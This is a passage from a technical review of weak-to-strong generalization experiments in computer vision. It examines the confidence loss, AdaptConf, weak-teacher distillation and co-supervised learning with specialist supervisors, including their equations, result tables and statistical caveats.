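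But weak labels can only bring out distinctions the student already represents, so a student with pretraining unrelated to the task would be useless for the experiment. Burns and colleagues describe the DINO result as a case of latent task knowledge. That description fits well for a network that places images of lynxes near each other without having seen the label. The worry that language models had seen human answers doesn't apply to DINO, which had seen none.

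The reply is weaker for superhuman models. The people who built ImageNet could recognise its categories, so they could arrange the collection around them. Nobody could deliberately arrange training data around distinctions that no person can make. The experiment is good evidence that a student can do without labels in pretraining, but it doesn't show how well weak labels would bring out a distinction that nobody had in mind when choosing the data.

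### How closely pretraining must match the task

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how much pretraining must have in common with the task. They used a simplified mathematical model and then language models. In the mathematical model, each input $x$ is a random vector that varies more along one direction, $v$, than along any other. The correct label depends on a direction $v_*$:

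$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\;I+\lambda vv^{\top}),\qquad y=f(v_*^{\top}x),\qquad \rho=|v^{\top}v_*|$$

$\lambda$ (unrelated to the one in DINO) sets how strongly $v$ stands out. Pretraining estimates $v$ from unlabelled inputs only. If $\rho$ is 1, the most prominent variation in the data is exactly what the task depends on, and if $\rho$ is 0, the two are unrelated.

Yao and colleagues show that in this model, when $x$ has very many dimensions, a student with random initial weights learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. If the signal is strong enough and $\rho$ is high enough, pretraining starts the student close enough to $v_*$ that training on weak labels moves it closer, up to a limit that depends partly on the supervisor's errors. In simulations with 200 dimensions and brief training on weak labels, students outperformed their supervisor only when $\rho$ was above a threshold.

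This pretraining is as label-free as DINO's. Gathering ImageNet's photographs by category plausibly makes the variation that matters for the task more prominent, as a higher $\rho$ does in the model. On this account, weak-to-strong generalization requires some leakage of categories, at least on hard tasks. The restriction to hard tasks matters because the model assumes a task that a network cannot learn from a random start with the examples available. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that weak-to-strong generalization occurs without pretraining in other theoretical models, and they limit their claim of necessity to language models. AlexNet learned to classify images from a random start, and some later image experiments train students from scratch.

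For the language models, Yao and colleagues used 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint they froze the network and trained a linear layer to predict which chatbot answers people consider more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a smaller model such as Pythia-1B. The Pythia student did not outperform its supervisor for roughly the first 15 checkpoints, then improved and eventually levelled off. Its accuracy closely followed that of a linear probe on the same features. On the harmlessness data, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the Pythia student's results.

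These experiments show that pretraining matters, but they cannot separate leakage from better features, because a later checkpoint of a language model has both trained on more human judgements and formed better representations. Using checkpoints from DINO's pretraining would avoid part of this problem, since that pretraining uses no labels. Pretraining DINO on random web images instead of ImageNet would also remove much of the category hint.

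## Adaptive confidence distillation, February 2024

OpenAI trained its image students to reproduce all of AlexNet's labels, including the wrong ones. For language tasks, Burns and colleagues had also designed a loss that reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the labels. With their smallest supervisor and largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Two months later, Guo and colleagues, at Huawei and the University of Sydney, tried this loss on images and compared it with their own variant, adaptive confidence distillation (AdaptConf), which computes a separate weight for each image.

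### The confidence loss

The confidence loss has two cross-entropy terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,H(q,p)+\alpha\,H(\hat p,p)$$

Here $q$ is the supervisor's label, $p$ is the student's probability distribution and $\hat p$ is the student's first choice, written as a hard label. The first term is the naive training loss. The second equals $-\log p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the student's first choice, so it falls as the student becomes more certain of that choice. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. At $\alpha = 0$ the loss is the same as in naive training, and at $\alpha = 1$ the supervisor's labels would have no effect.

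Cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, so the two terms combine into one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = H\big((1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,\hat p,\;p\big)$$

In other words, the student trains on a label that is partly the supervisor's and partly its own. Suppose the supervisor's soft label is 0.6 for tabby cat, 0.3 for lynx and 0.1 for fox, and the student's first choice is lynx. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the mixed label is 0.30 for tabby cat, 0.65 for lynx and 0.05 for fox, so lynx is now the top class. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, tabby cat stays ahead, at 0.48 to 0.44. In general, the student's choice comes out ahead of the supervisor's if

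$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} > q(\text{supervisor's choice})-q(\text{student's choice})$$

At 0.5 the left side is 1, so the student's choice wins against any soft label and ties with a hard one.

Early in training, a student's predictions are poor, and a large $\alpha$ would reinforce them. Burns and colleagues therefore started $\alpha$ at zero and raised it over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others.

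A student can also minimize the second term by predicting the same class for every input with complete certainty. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the threshold for a hard prediction in their two-class language tasks so that exactly half of each batch fell on each side. This adjustment usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few cases, and they consider it practical only when there are few classes. Guo and colleagues left it out and used the student's top class, so in their version only the supervisor's labels counteract a collapse onto one class.

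### The weight for each image

A fixed $\alpha$ treats every image alike, and Guo and colleagues objected that it needs manual tuning. Burns and colleagues had briefly tried a loss that adapts to each example, with a target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. It beat naive training on two language tasks but did worse than their main confidence loss. AdaptConf keeps the form of the confidence loss and replaces $\alpha$ with a function of the image:

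$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AC}} = (1-\beta(x))\,H(q,p)+\beta(x)\,H(\hat p,p)$$

$$\beta(x)=\frac{\exp H(\hat p,p)}{\exp H(\hat p,p)+\exp H(\hat q,p)}$$

The new symbol, $\hat q$, is the supervisor's first choice as a hard label. The weight looks complicated, but it depends on only two numbers. $H(\hat p,p)$ is $-\log p_{\max}$, so its exponential is $1/p_{\max}$. If $p_w$ is the student's probability for the supervisor's first choice, the other exponential is $1/p_w$. The formula becomes

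$$\beta(x)=\frac{1/p_{\max}}{1/p_{\max}+1/p_w}=\frac{p_w}{p_w+p_{\max}}$$

Since no class has a higher probability than the student's first choice, $\beta$ is never above 1/2. It equals 1/2 whenever the two models have the same first choice, however confident the student is. When their first choices differ, $\beta$ shrinks as the student becomes more confident. The last column of the table shows the weight with the signs in the exponents reversed, which gives $p_{\max}/(p_w+p_{\max})$.

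| Student's first choice | $p_{\max}$ | $p_w$ | $\beta$ as printed | $\beta$ with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the supervisor's | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same as the supervisor's | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Different | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Different | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

In the last row, the student gives its own choice a probability of 0.80 and the supervisor's choice 0.05, yet the printed formula puts 94% of the weight on the supervisor's label. Guo and colleagues describe the opposite weighting. They treat a prediction close to a hard label as confident, and they want a confident student's prediction to count for more. Reversing the formula would do that, so the paper may contain a sign error that isn't in the code.

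The paper's other evidence doesn't settle the matter. Guo and colleagues report that the share of CIFAR-100 images with $\beta$ at 0.5 grew during training, but both versions give 0.5 when the models agree. Their temperature test is a little more informative. A temperature $T$ changes the printed weight to

$$\beta(x)=\frac{1}{1+(p_{\max}/p_w)^{1/T}}$$

In the example with 0.80 and 0.05, $\beta$ rises to 1/3 at a temperature of 4 and is practically zero at 0.1. At very high temperatures it approaches 1/2 for all images, and AdaptConf becomes the confidence loss with $\alpha$ at 0.5. Guo and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 8 and found that the results varied less than those of the confidence loss did for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.9. If the signs were reversed, a student at a temperature of 0.1 would train almost entirely on its own predictions wherever it disagreed with the supervisor,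 which should work badly for a network that starts from random weights. The stable results are therefore slight evidence for the printed formula. They would be weaker evidence if the students also trained on correct labels, which could fix their mistakes.

However, the settings for the few-shot and noisy-label experiments include thresholds that do not appear in the formula, so the formula does not fully describe what ran in those experiments. Readers can determine which weighting produced the results only from the released code. It is safer to treat the results as evidence about that implementation than as support for the reasoning behind it.

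The printed weighting could still help, though for a different reason. It would mainly sharpen labels on which two different networks agree, and such labels are probably right more often than the rest. Where the models agree, it mixes the supervisor's soft label equally with a hard label for the same class, so a label of 0.6 for tabby cat, 0.3 for lynx and 0.1 for fox becomes 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Where the student confidently disagrees, the label hardly changes, so the student's prediction would rarely override the supervisor's.

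### Results on ImageNet

In most of their experiments, Guo and colleagues gave the student correct labels as well as the supervisor's. In a smaller number, they used only the supervisor's labels, which is the weak-to-strong setting as Burns and colleagues defined it. Their main ImageNet experiment covers both settings. The supervisor is a ResNet-50 with 80.36% accuracy. The usual figure is 76%, and a better training recipe would explain the difference. The student is a base-size vision transformer, ViT-B, pretrained as a masked autoencoder on unlabeled ImageNet photographs. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network for 100 epochs instead of training a probe. Plain distillation in the table means training on the supervisor's soft labels without a confidence term.

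| Method | Weak and correct labels | Weak labels only | PGR, weak labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, no supervisor | 83.53% | – | – |
| Plain distillation | 83.62% | 82.32% | 62% |
| Confidence loss | 83.70% | 82.38% | 64% |
| AdaptConf | 83.86% | 82.51% | 68% |

*Vision Superalignment* claims in its abstract that the method surpasses fine-tuning strong models on whole datasets. That claim rests on the results for a student that also saw the correct labels, where AdaptConf added 0.33 points. Like the reversed distillation of Yuan and colleagues, this gain shows only that a weak teacher can help a student that already has the correct labels. With weak labels only, the student finished about a point below the ceiling.

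The weak-only results do show a student outperforming its supervisor, by 2.15 points with AdaptConf. But plain distillation already accounts for 1.96 of those points. The confidence loss adds 0.06, and the adaptive weight another 0.13. If two students differ on 5% of the 50,000 validation images in whether they are right, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{50{,}000}}=0.1\text{ percentage points}$$

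By this estimate, the confidence loss's lead over plain distillation could easily be due to chance, and AdaptConf's lead of 0.19 points is about two standard errors. Variation between training runs, which Guo and colleagues don't report for ImageNet, would add to the uncertainty.

The supervisor and the ceiling are only 3.17 points apart, so each tenth of a point in accuracy changes PGR by about 3 percentage points. OpenAI's gap between AlexNet and the ViT-B/8 ceiling was almost six times as wide. Jeon and colleagues later tested that pair using Guo and colleagues' own implementation and found that the ordinary confidence loss scored slightly higher than AdaptConf, at 68.3% to 67.9%.

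The labels may also have been less weak than they appear, because Guo and colleagues describe no split between the supervisor's training images and the student's. If the ResNet-50 labelled photographs it had trained on, its labels were probably more accurate than the 80.36% it scored on new images. Random alterations to the images would reduce this advantage but probably not remove it. The PGRs of 62% to 68% may therefore be too high, and they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

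Students in two further ImageNet experiments started from random weights and also received correct labels. With a ResNet-18 teacher (69.75% accuracy), a ResNet-34 reached 74.16% using AdaptConf and 73.68% using plain distillation, compared with 73.47% without the teacher. With MobileNetV1, a compact network with 71.57% accuracy, as the teacher, a ResNet-50 reached 76.94% using AdaptConf and 76.52% using plain distillation, compared with 76.22% without it. The training recipe already included label smoothing, so these gains can't come simply from adding it, though a weak teacher may still act as a better-adjusted form of smoothing.

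### CIFAR-100 students without pretraining

Guo and colleagues ran more weak-only experiments on CIFAR-100 and averaged each result over three runs. The bracketed PGRs in the table are calculated from the published accuracies. The ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on the correct labels alone. ShuffleNet is another compact network, while WRN-40-2 and ResNet32×4 are wide residual networks.

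| Supervisor (accuracy) | Student (ceiling) | Plain distillation | Confidence loss | AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV1 (72.40%) | ResNet32×4 (79.90%) | 77.92% (74%) | 78.25% (78%) | 78.48% (81%) |
| ShuffleNetV1 (72.40%) | WRN-40-2 (77.20%) | 76.45% (84%) | 76.37% (83%) | 76.66% (89%) |
| MobileNetV2 (66.85%) | VGG13 (75.26%) | 72.13% (63%) | 72.51% (67%) | 72.93% (72%) |
| MobileNetV2 (66.85%) | ResNet50 (80.43%) | 73.32% (48%) | 74.48% (56%) | 74.67% (58%) |
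| ShuffleNetV2 (74.44%) | ResNet32×4 (79.90%) | 78.27% (70%) | 78.81% (80%) | 79.04% (84%) |

Every student beats its supervisor by at least 3.8 points. AdaptConf comes first in every row, but it leads the confidence loss by only 0.19 to 0.42 points. With 10,000 test images, a single accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the lead in any one row isn't convincing on its own. AdaptConf's lead across all the rows is better evidence, although the rows share a test set and some of the same networks. The settings listed for CIFAR-100 don't include the values of $\alpha$ or the temperature, so it's hard to tell whether the confidence loss was as well tuned as AdaptConf.

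The confidence term made the most difference when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. With MobileNetV2 supervising ResNet50, it added 1.16 points to plain distillation, and the adaptive weight added only 0.19 more. When the ResNet50 also had correct labels, plain distillation lowered its accuracy from 80.43% to 78.64%, presumably because it kept training the student to match a much weaker network. With the confidence loss, accuracy was 80.75%, and with AdaptConf it was 80.98%. So a student may need some freedom to depart from a much weaker supervisor, but these results give little reason to prefer the more complicated adaptive weight.

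Guo and colleagues present their study as one of vision foundation models, meaning networks pretrained on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 students, however, started from random weights, so their gains must come from something other than weak labels bringing out pretrained knowledge. A stronger architecture may learn the regular patterns in the labels more easily than the supervisor's individual mistakes, and the soft labels may also have helped.

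The lack of a described split matters more here than on ImageNet, because networks can often fit CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images almost perfectly. Many of the supervisors' labels may therefore have been close to the correct ones, as in the experiments of Furlanello and colleagues. The results show that a student without pretraining can outperform the network that taught it, but they can't show whether weak supervision draws out latent knowledge. Only the experiment with the masked-autoencoder student comes close to testing that.

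### Species, few-shot learning and noisy labels

The same pretrained ViT-B also learned to identify species in iNaturalist. (Guo and colleagues describe the 2018 version of the dataset but label the results 2019.) Their reported gain implies a supervisor accuracy of about 67.4%, and the student's ceiling, its accuracy when trained on correct labels alone, was 75.28%. With weak labels only, the student reached 71.57% with plain distillation, 71.73% with the confidence loss and 71.99% with AdaptConf, for PGRs of about 53%, 55% and 58%. The methods rank in the same order as on ImageNet, but these PGRs are less sensitive to small differences in accuracy because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is larger, at nearly 8 points. Adding correct labels brought AdaptConf to 76.03%, 0.75 points above the ceiling.

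In the few-shot experiments, a network had to tell apart five categories from one or five examples of each. Guo and colleagues used miniImageNet, a set of small images from 100 ImageNet categories, and used smaller residual networks to teach a 36-layer one. After the first stage of training, AdaptConf raised the student's one-example accuracy from 60.91% to 61.50% with a 12-layer teacher and to 62.29% with an 18-layer one. The 18-layer teacher scored 60.83%, only 0.08 points below the student trained alone, so it was hardly a weak supervisor, and a PGR calculated from that gap would exceed 1,800%. In some second-stage runs, the teachers outscored the student trained alone, at 65.26% and 66.51% against 65.08%, so those runs don't test weak-to-strong generalization.

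In the noisy-label experiments, Guo and colleagues corrupted 20% or 40% of the training labels, depending on the type of noise, and used an 18-layer residual network to teach a 34-layer one. On CIFAR-10, the student was as accurate with AdaptConf as it was without a teacher, while the confidence loss lowered its accuracy by about a point. On CIFAR-100, AdaptConf raised accuracy by 0.81 points when the wrong labels came from similar classes and by 0.44 when they were random. These tests help show how well the method tolerates bad labels, but the students again learned from more than the weak supervisor's labels.

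Other researchers have also varied the weight during training. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) combines cross-entropy with a confidence loss through an adaptive weight, and applies this to 700,000 pairs of videos with imperfect labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) instead changes the loss according to the supervisor's confidence, on the grounds that the warm-up in the confidence loss needs careful tuning. The supervisor is fixed, so the student's early mistakes cannot affect the choice of loss. When GPT-2 supervised a larger version of itself in recognising harmless answers, the results again differed by less than a point: 93.44% for this method, 93.05% for ordinary cross-entropy and 92.81% for the confidence loss.

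### A weak teacher early in training

A weak teacher can also save training time when correct labels are available. Li, Chai and Heide (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, trained students on correct labels throughout and added a distillation term at the start:

$$\mathcal{L}(u)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}+\gamma\,\lambda(u)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

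$\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary loss on correct labels, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$ measures the distance between the student's outputs and the teacher's, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The weight $\lambda(u)$ depends on the stage of training, $u$. It rises briefly, stays level and then declines. It drops to zero permanently once the student has matched or beaten the teacher in two consecutive validation tests.

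With a ResNet-18 teacher of 70.73% accuracy and Muon, a recent training algorithm, a ResNet-50 reached 65% accuracy on ImageNet after 4 epochs instead of 19, a speedup of 4.75 times. The speedup was 2.86 times with AdamW and 1.62 times with SGD, two more established algorithms. Final accuracy changed little, rising from 76.52% to 76.81% with SGD and staying at 77.11% with Muon. A small vision transformer taught by MobileNetV2 reached 50% accuracy 1.45 times as fast, but its final accuracy was half a percentage point lower.

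The speedups are for reaching 65% accuracy, which is 12 points below the ResNet-50's final accuracy and also below the teacher's, so they don't mean that a whole training run becomes several times shorter. Li and colleagues also measure the speedups in epochs, which leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher and, if no suitable one is available, to train it.

The benefit depended on how weak the teacher was. Li and colleagues recommend a teacher up to 15% less accurate, in relative terms, than the student would be without help. When they used MobileNetV3-Small, which they class as too weak, the ResNet-50 took 37 epochs to reach 65% accuracy instead of 19. A ResNet-50 teaching the less accurate MobileNetV2 saved only 3 epochs out of 60. They found that the weakest teacher spread its probability most widely over the classes and the strongest least widely. They conclude that a useful teacher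 must be informative enough to guide the student but not too hard to imitate.

Those comparisons also changed the teacher's architecture, and one changed the student. An object-detection experiment avoids both problems by using the same teacher network at three stages of its training. The three versions scored about 12.8%, 19.5% and 26.2% on AP50, a detection metric. Without a teacher, the student took 10 epochs to reach 20%. The middle version cut this to 6, while the other two cut it only to 9. This is better evidence that the teacher's performance level matters, although the training set had only 5,000 images.

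AlexNet, at 56.6%, is about 26% less accurate than a ResNet-50 trained on correct labels, which puts it outside the recommended range. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's result, because a student that has correct labels soon has little to learn from a much weaker network, whereas OpenAI's student had no other source of labels. Li and colleagues' stopping rule also needs correctly labelled validation images to detect when the student has caught up. The confidence loss reduces the supervisor's influence during training too, but on a fixed schedule that requires no correct labels.

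## Several specialist supervisors for one student, February 2024

In February 2024, Liu and Alahi, at EPFL in Switzerland, tried giving the student several specialist supervisors, a method they call co-supervised learning. Each specialist covers one part of the task, and the student's predictions determine which specialist labels each image. The confidence losses, from the same month, instead changed how a student used one supervisor's labels.

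### Making AlexNet weaker

Liu and Alahi first measured how well naive training works as supervision gets worse. They retrained AlexNet's classification head, the part that turns features into category scores, for different numbers of iterations, and used each version to supervise a DINO vision transformer. PGR fell steadily as the supervisor became less accurate. They took this as a warning, since the gap between people and future models could be much wider than the one in OpenAI's experiment.

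They describe PGR as substantial when the supervisor is close to the student's ceiling of 74%, but even the fully trained AlexNet, at 56.6%, is 17 points below that ceiling. The curve covers supervisors from poor to mediocre, so it doesn't show what happens when the supervisor is nearly as good as the student could be.

A falling PGR also doesn't mean the student improves less, because the gap widens at the same time. If a supervisor had 30% accuracy and its student reached 45%, the student would have gained 15 points, about twice as much as OpenAI's ViT-B/8 student did, but its PGR would be only 34%.

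A supervisor with an undertrained head is weak only in its last step, because its features come from the complete AlexNet. More training would correct many of its mistakes, which may not be true of a person labelling something too difficult for them.

### From a generalist to specialists

Co-supervised learning borrows from the mixture of experts, a design from the early 1990s in which several networks each handle part of a task and a router chooses between them. Normally, the router and the experts learn from correct labels. Liu and Alahi assume that the experts are fixed, as human specialists largely are, and that nobody has correct labels for the student's images, so the student has to act as the router.

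A majority vote would be simpler, but it works only if most of the voters know the answer. If eight specialists each know a different eighth of the categories, only one of them knows the answer for any given image.

The method goes through these steps:

1. A generalist supervisor, which knows all the categories, labels the training images, and the student trains on its labels. This is ordinary naive training.
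2. The student predicts a category for each training image.
3. The prediction determines which specialist is the most plausible supervisor for that image, and the chosen specialist labels it.
4. A filter removes labels that look unreliable.
5. The student trains on the remaining labels.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat with a larger number of narrower specialists.

The rule for choosing a specialist in step 3 is

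$$\hat z=\arg\max_{z}\;p(z\mid x)\,p(\hat y\mid x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\hat y$ is the student's prediction and $z$ is one of the specialists. The first factor is the probability that the image belongs to that specialist's area. It can come from a separate classifier or be the same for every specialist. The second factor is the probability that the specialist assigns to the student's prediction.

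Liu and Alahi compare the procedure to expectation-maximization, a standard way of fitting a model when the data depend on something unobserved, which here is the area each image belongs to. Expectation-maximization alternates between estimating the unobserved variable from the current model and refitting the model to that estimate. The comparison is loose, because expectation-maximization fits one model to fixed data, and no round can make the fit worse. Co-supervised learning has no such guarantee, since the labels change every round and the student's guess takes the place of the unknown correct answer.

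### Who labels the husky

The code that Liu and Alahi released, mirrored on uithub, divides ImageNet's categories by number. With four specialists, the first handles categories 0 to 249 and the second 250 to 499. Malamute is number 249 and Siberian husky is number 250, so these two very similar sled dogs go to different specialists.

Suppose the photograph shows a Siberian husky. The first specialist has never trained on that category. It gives 0.55 to malamute and most of the rest to other dogs. The second specialist gives 0.80 to Siberian husky and 0.05 to dalmatian. Each gives about 0.0001 to any category outside its own range. If both specialists are equally likely beforehand, the outcome depends on the student's guess as follows (the probabilities are invented):

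| Student's guess | First specialist's probability for it | Second specialist's probability for it | Chosen specialist | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 0.0001 | 0.80 | Second | Siberian husky (correct) |
| Dalmatian | 0.0001 | 0.05 | Second | Siberian husky (correct) |
| Malamute | 0.55 | 0.0001 | First | Malamute (wrong) |

A wrong guess from the student can still lead to the specialist who can correct it, as dalmatian does. Malamute is a much better guess but leads to the wrong specialist. The second specialist's confidence in the correct answer makes no difference there, because the choice depends only on how much probability each specialist gives to the student's guess.

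With class specialists, the student's first choice almost completely determines who labels the image. The released code simplifies the rule accordingly and sends each image to the specialist whose range contains the student's top category. Since specialists rarely name categories they haven't trained on, the accuracy of their combined labels is roughly

$$\text{share of images sent to the right specialist}\times\text{specialists' accuracy on those images}$$

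If the student sends 85% of the images to the right specialist and the specialists label 70% of those correctly, about 60% of the labels are right. Better specialists cannot raise that figure above 85%.

The numbering helps because neighbouring ImageNet categories are often related, so the student's mistakes will usually stay within the same range. But the code has the student choose specialists for the same 40,000 images it has just trained on. To the extent that it has memorised the generalist's labels, its choices repeat the generalist's mistakes. Training one student on half of the images and using it to assign the other half to specialists would avoid this.

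### Two consistency filters

Even several specialists will mislabel some images. A common remedy is to drop the examples on which the student's loss is highest, but this requires an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Liu and Alahi report that existing estimation methods gave figures far from what they observed, because those methods assume models or examples are independent.

They rely on agreement instead. Each specialist gets a local student, which learns only from that specialist's labels, while a global student learns from all of them. A label has to pass two tests:

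$$d(\hat y_{\text{local}},\,\tilde y)<\bar\epsilon,\qquad d(\hat y_{\text{global}},\,\hat y_{\text{local}})<\bar\epsilon$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the specialist's label, the two $\hat y$ are the students' predictions, $d$ is a measure of disagreement and $\bar\epsilon$ is a threshold. The first test compares the specialist with its local student, and the second compares the local student with the global one. In the experiments, two outputs count as consistent if they agree within the top three categories. This criterion is deliberately lenient, so each round removes only the most suspicious labels, though several rounds together remove many.

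The released code is a reduced version and has no local students. It calculates the share of images for which the specialist's label is among the previous student's top three categories. If that share is 70%, it keeps the 70% of images on which the student's loss is lowest. It then trains a new probe for proportionally more epochs, so the number of updates stays about the same.

The filter would probably miss the error in the husky example, because the student and the specialist both chose malamute. When the student guessed dalmatian, the filter would keep the correct label only if Siberian husky was among the student's next choices. The filter removes labels that the student ranks low, including some corrections it could have learned from. Like the confidence loss, it gives the student's existing predictions more influence.

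### Eight specialists on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Liu and Alahi used AlexNet's convolutional layers with a new single-layer head as the supervisor. They trained the head for only one pass over the training set to widen the gap between supervisor and student. The student was a linear probe on DINOv2's ViT-B/14, with OpenAI's split of 40,000 training and 10,000 test images. They started with the generalist supervisor, then used 2 specialists with 500 categories each, then 4 with 250 and finally 8 with 125.

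Liu and Alahi tested how good the specialists could be together by using an oracle that looks up the correct category and always picks the right specialist. Each doubling of the number of specialists raised the accuracy of the oracle's labels by more than 5 percentage points, or more than 15 points from one supervisor to eight. When the student chose the specialists instead, it achieved about two thirds of the improvement, so the labels it collected were probably about 10 points more accurate than the generalist's. The gain had not levelled off at eight specialists.

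With eight specialists and filtering, PGR was more than 15% higher than with the generalist alone, for both hard and soft labels. Liu and Alahi most likely mean percentage points, because their plotting script expresses PGR in per cent, which makes the difference between two bars a difference in points. From a PGR of 45%, for example, a gain of 15 points would reach 60%, while a relative gain of 15% would reach only about 52%.

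Since the gain appeared with hard labels too, label smoothing can't be the whole explanation. Filtering helped in every setting they tried. The gain is also well outside sampling error. If the supervisor was 20 to 40 points below the ceiling, 15 points of PGR correspond to 3 to 6 points of accuracy, and the standard error with 10,000 test images is about half a point. When Jeon and colleagues later reran the method with seven supervisors and a stronger AlexNet, the method reached 68.6%, compared with 66.8% for naive training.

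Some details of the code make the exact size of the gain less certain:

- The plotting script uses a fixed ceiling of 74%. That is the ceiling of the original DINO ViT-B/8 in OpenAI's code, but the student here uses DINOv2, whose ceiling is probably higher. If the generalist had 45% accuracy and the real ceiling were 80%, a gain of 15 PGR points would shrink to about 12.
- The scripts select DINOv2's small vision transformer rather than the base-size one in the paper, and stop training the supervisors' heads after 1,000 updates, about a fifth of one pass.
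- The recorded accuracy is the student's best test result over all epochs. This applies to the generalist's student as well, but the filtered runs last for more epochs and so have more chances at a lucky result.
- The error bars for every number of supervisors show the variation between runs with a single supervisor. They therefore don't indicate how much the results with eight specialists varied.

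### Better labels or better generalization

The script measures every PGR from the generalist's accuracy, even when the student learns from specialists. This is reasonable if the aim is to get the best student out of the available supervisors. But part of the increase then comes from better labels, and the student may be no better than before at surpassing the labels it receives. Invented accuracies that match the reported gains show how this could happen:

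| Supervision | Accuracy of labels | Student's accuracy | PGR measured from the generalist | PGR measured from the labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 45% | 58% | 45% | 45% |
| Eight specialists | 55% | 62.5% | 60% | 39% |

In this case the labels improve by 10 points, but the student improves by only 4.5 because it was already correcting many of the generalist's errors. PGR rises 15 points on one measure and falls on the other. Readers need the accuracies of the labels and the student, as well as the gain in PGR, to tell which case applies.

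It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from specialised knowledge. A specialist for 125 categories has an easier task than a generalist because it has 875 fewer wrong answers to choose from. The generalist would have the same advantage if the program ignored its scores for all categories outside the range the student had picked. In the husky example, a generalist that gives similar scores to malamute and Siberian husky would have to choose Siberian husky if the student's guess was dalmatian. Liu and Alahi don't report results for a generalist restricted in this way.

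The specialists also received more training per category. In the released code, every head trains on the same number of images, regardless of how many categories it covers. After 1,000 updates with 256 images each, the generalist has seen about 256 examples per category and each of the eight specialists has seen about 2,048, counting repeats. Together, the specialists received eight times as much training as the generalist. A generalist trained eight times as long would also be a stronger supervisor, and stronger supervisors have higher PGRs on Liu and Alahi's curve.

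### Six image styles

The ImageNet specialists each cover different categories. Liu and Alahi also used the DomainNet dataset to test specialists that cover the same categories in different styles of picture. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet to study how classifiers perform on unfamiliar kinds of images. It has about 600,000 images in 345 categories and six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches, photographs and quick drawings.

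The quick drawings come from players of an online game, 500 for each category. For the other styles, Peng and colleagues entered phrases such as "aeroplane painting" into several search engines and collected 1.2 million images. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours checking them. Two people looked at each image, and only the 423,500 that both accepted went into the dataset.

A classifier trained on one style does badly on the others. Peng and colleagues trained a 101-layer residual network on one style and tested it on another, and its accuracy averaged 26.5% over all 30 pairs. A 152-layer network averaged 28.1% overall, but less than 10% on pairs that included quick drawings. A supervisor trained on the right style could therefore be much more useful than one trained on a different style.

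Liu and Alahi first divided the styles between two specialists, one for clip art, quick drawings and sketches and the other for infographics, paintings and photographs. They then used six specialists with one style each. They trained the student on 80,000 images and tested it on another 20,000. Using six specialists and filtering instead of one supervisor raised PGR by 17 points with hard labels and 14 points with soft labels. These figures again treat the published percentages as points. Much of the gain came from going from two specialists to six, particularly with filtering.

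Choosing a specialist works differently on DomainNet. On ImageNet, a correct guess by the student identifies the one specialist that covers the category, but all six DomainNet specialists cover all 345 categories, so a guess of "bucket" doesn't indicate whether the picture is a sketch or a photograph. If every specialist is equally likely beforehand, the rule picks the one that agrees most with the student.

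Suppose the image is a sketch of a bucket and the student takes it for a cup. The sketch specialist gives 0.7 to bucket and 0.2 to cup, while the photograph specialist, which has never seen a sketch, gives 0.5 to cup and less to anything else. The rule picks the photograph specialist because it gives cup the higher probability, and the label is "cup". With six specialists, there are six chances for one to agree with the student's mistake. A classifier that recognises styles would prevent this. If it gave the sketch specialist a probability of 0.95 and the photograph specialist 0.05, multiplying these by each specialist's probability for cup would give 0.19 and 0.025, and the sketch specialist would label the image correctly.

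Liu and Alahi allow for both versions of the rule but don't specify which one they used for DomainNet, and the released code covers only ImageNet. If they used a style classifier, the gain would show that specialists help when something else identifies their area, but otherwise some of the gain could come from the student reinforcing its own predictions, much as it does with a confidence loss.

### What the method needs

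All the specialists learned from correct labels, as the weak supervisor does in every experiment of this kind. Here, someone also had to know how to divide the task, and each specialist had to be reliably better in its own part. ImageNet's numbered categories and DomainNet's named styles provide ready-made divisions. Human expertise is also divided into fields, such as medicine and law, but these overlap, and a hard question may not clearly belong to any of them. The question may also be too hard for every specialist, in which case the filter is the only defence against their errors.

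The student must also be good enough to choose between specialists after learning from the generalist alone. Liu and Alahi developed the method for very weak generalists, which is when the student's first guesses are least reliable. Their results show that a DINOv2 student can still choose well enough when the generalist is an undertrained AlexNet, but not how weak the generalist can be before the student sends most images to the wrong specialist.

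Liu and Alahi chose image recognition because it needs little computation, and they say they don't know whether their findings carry over to language understanding, generative models or reward models. Text generation looks especially difficult, because a long answer has no single category that could be used to choose a specialist.

### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

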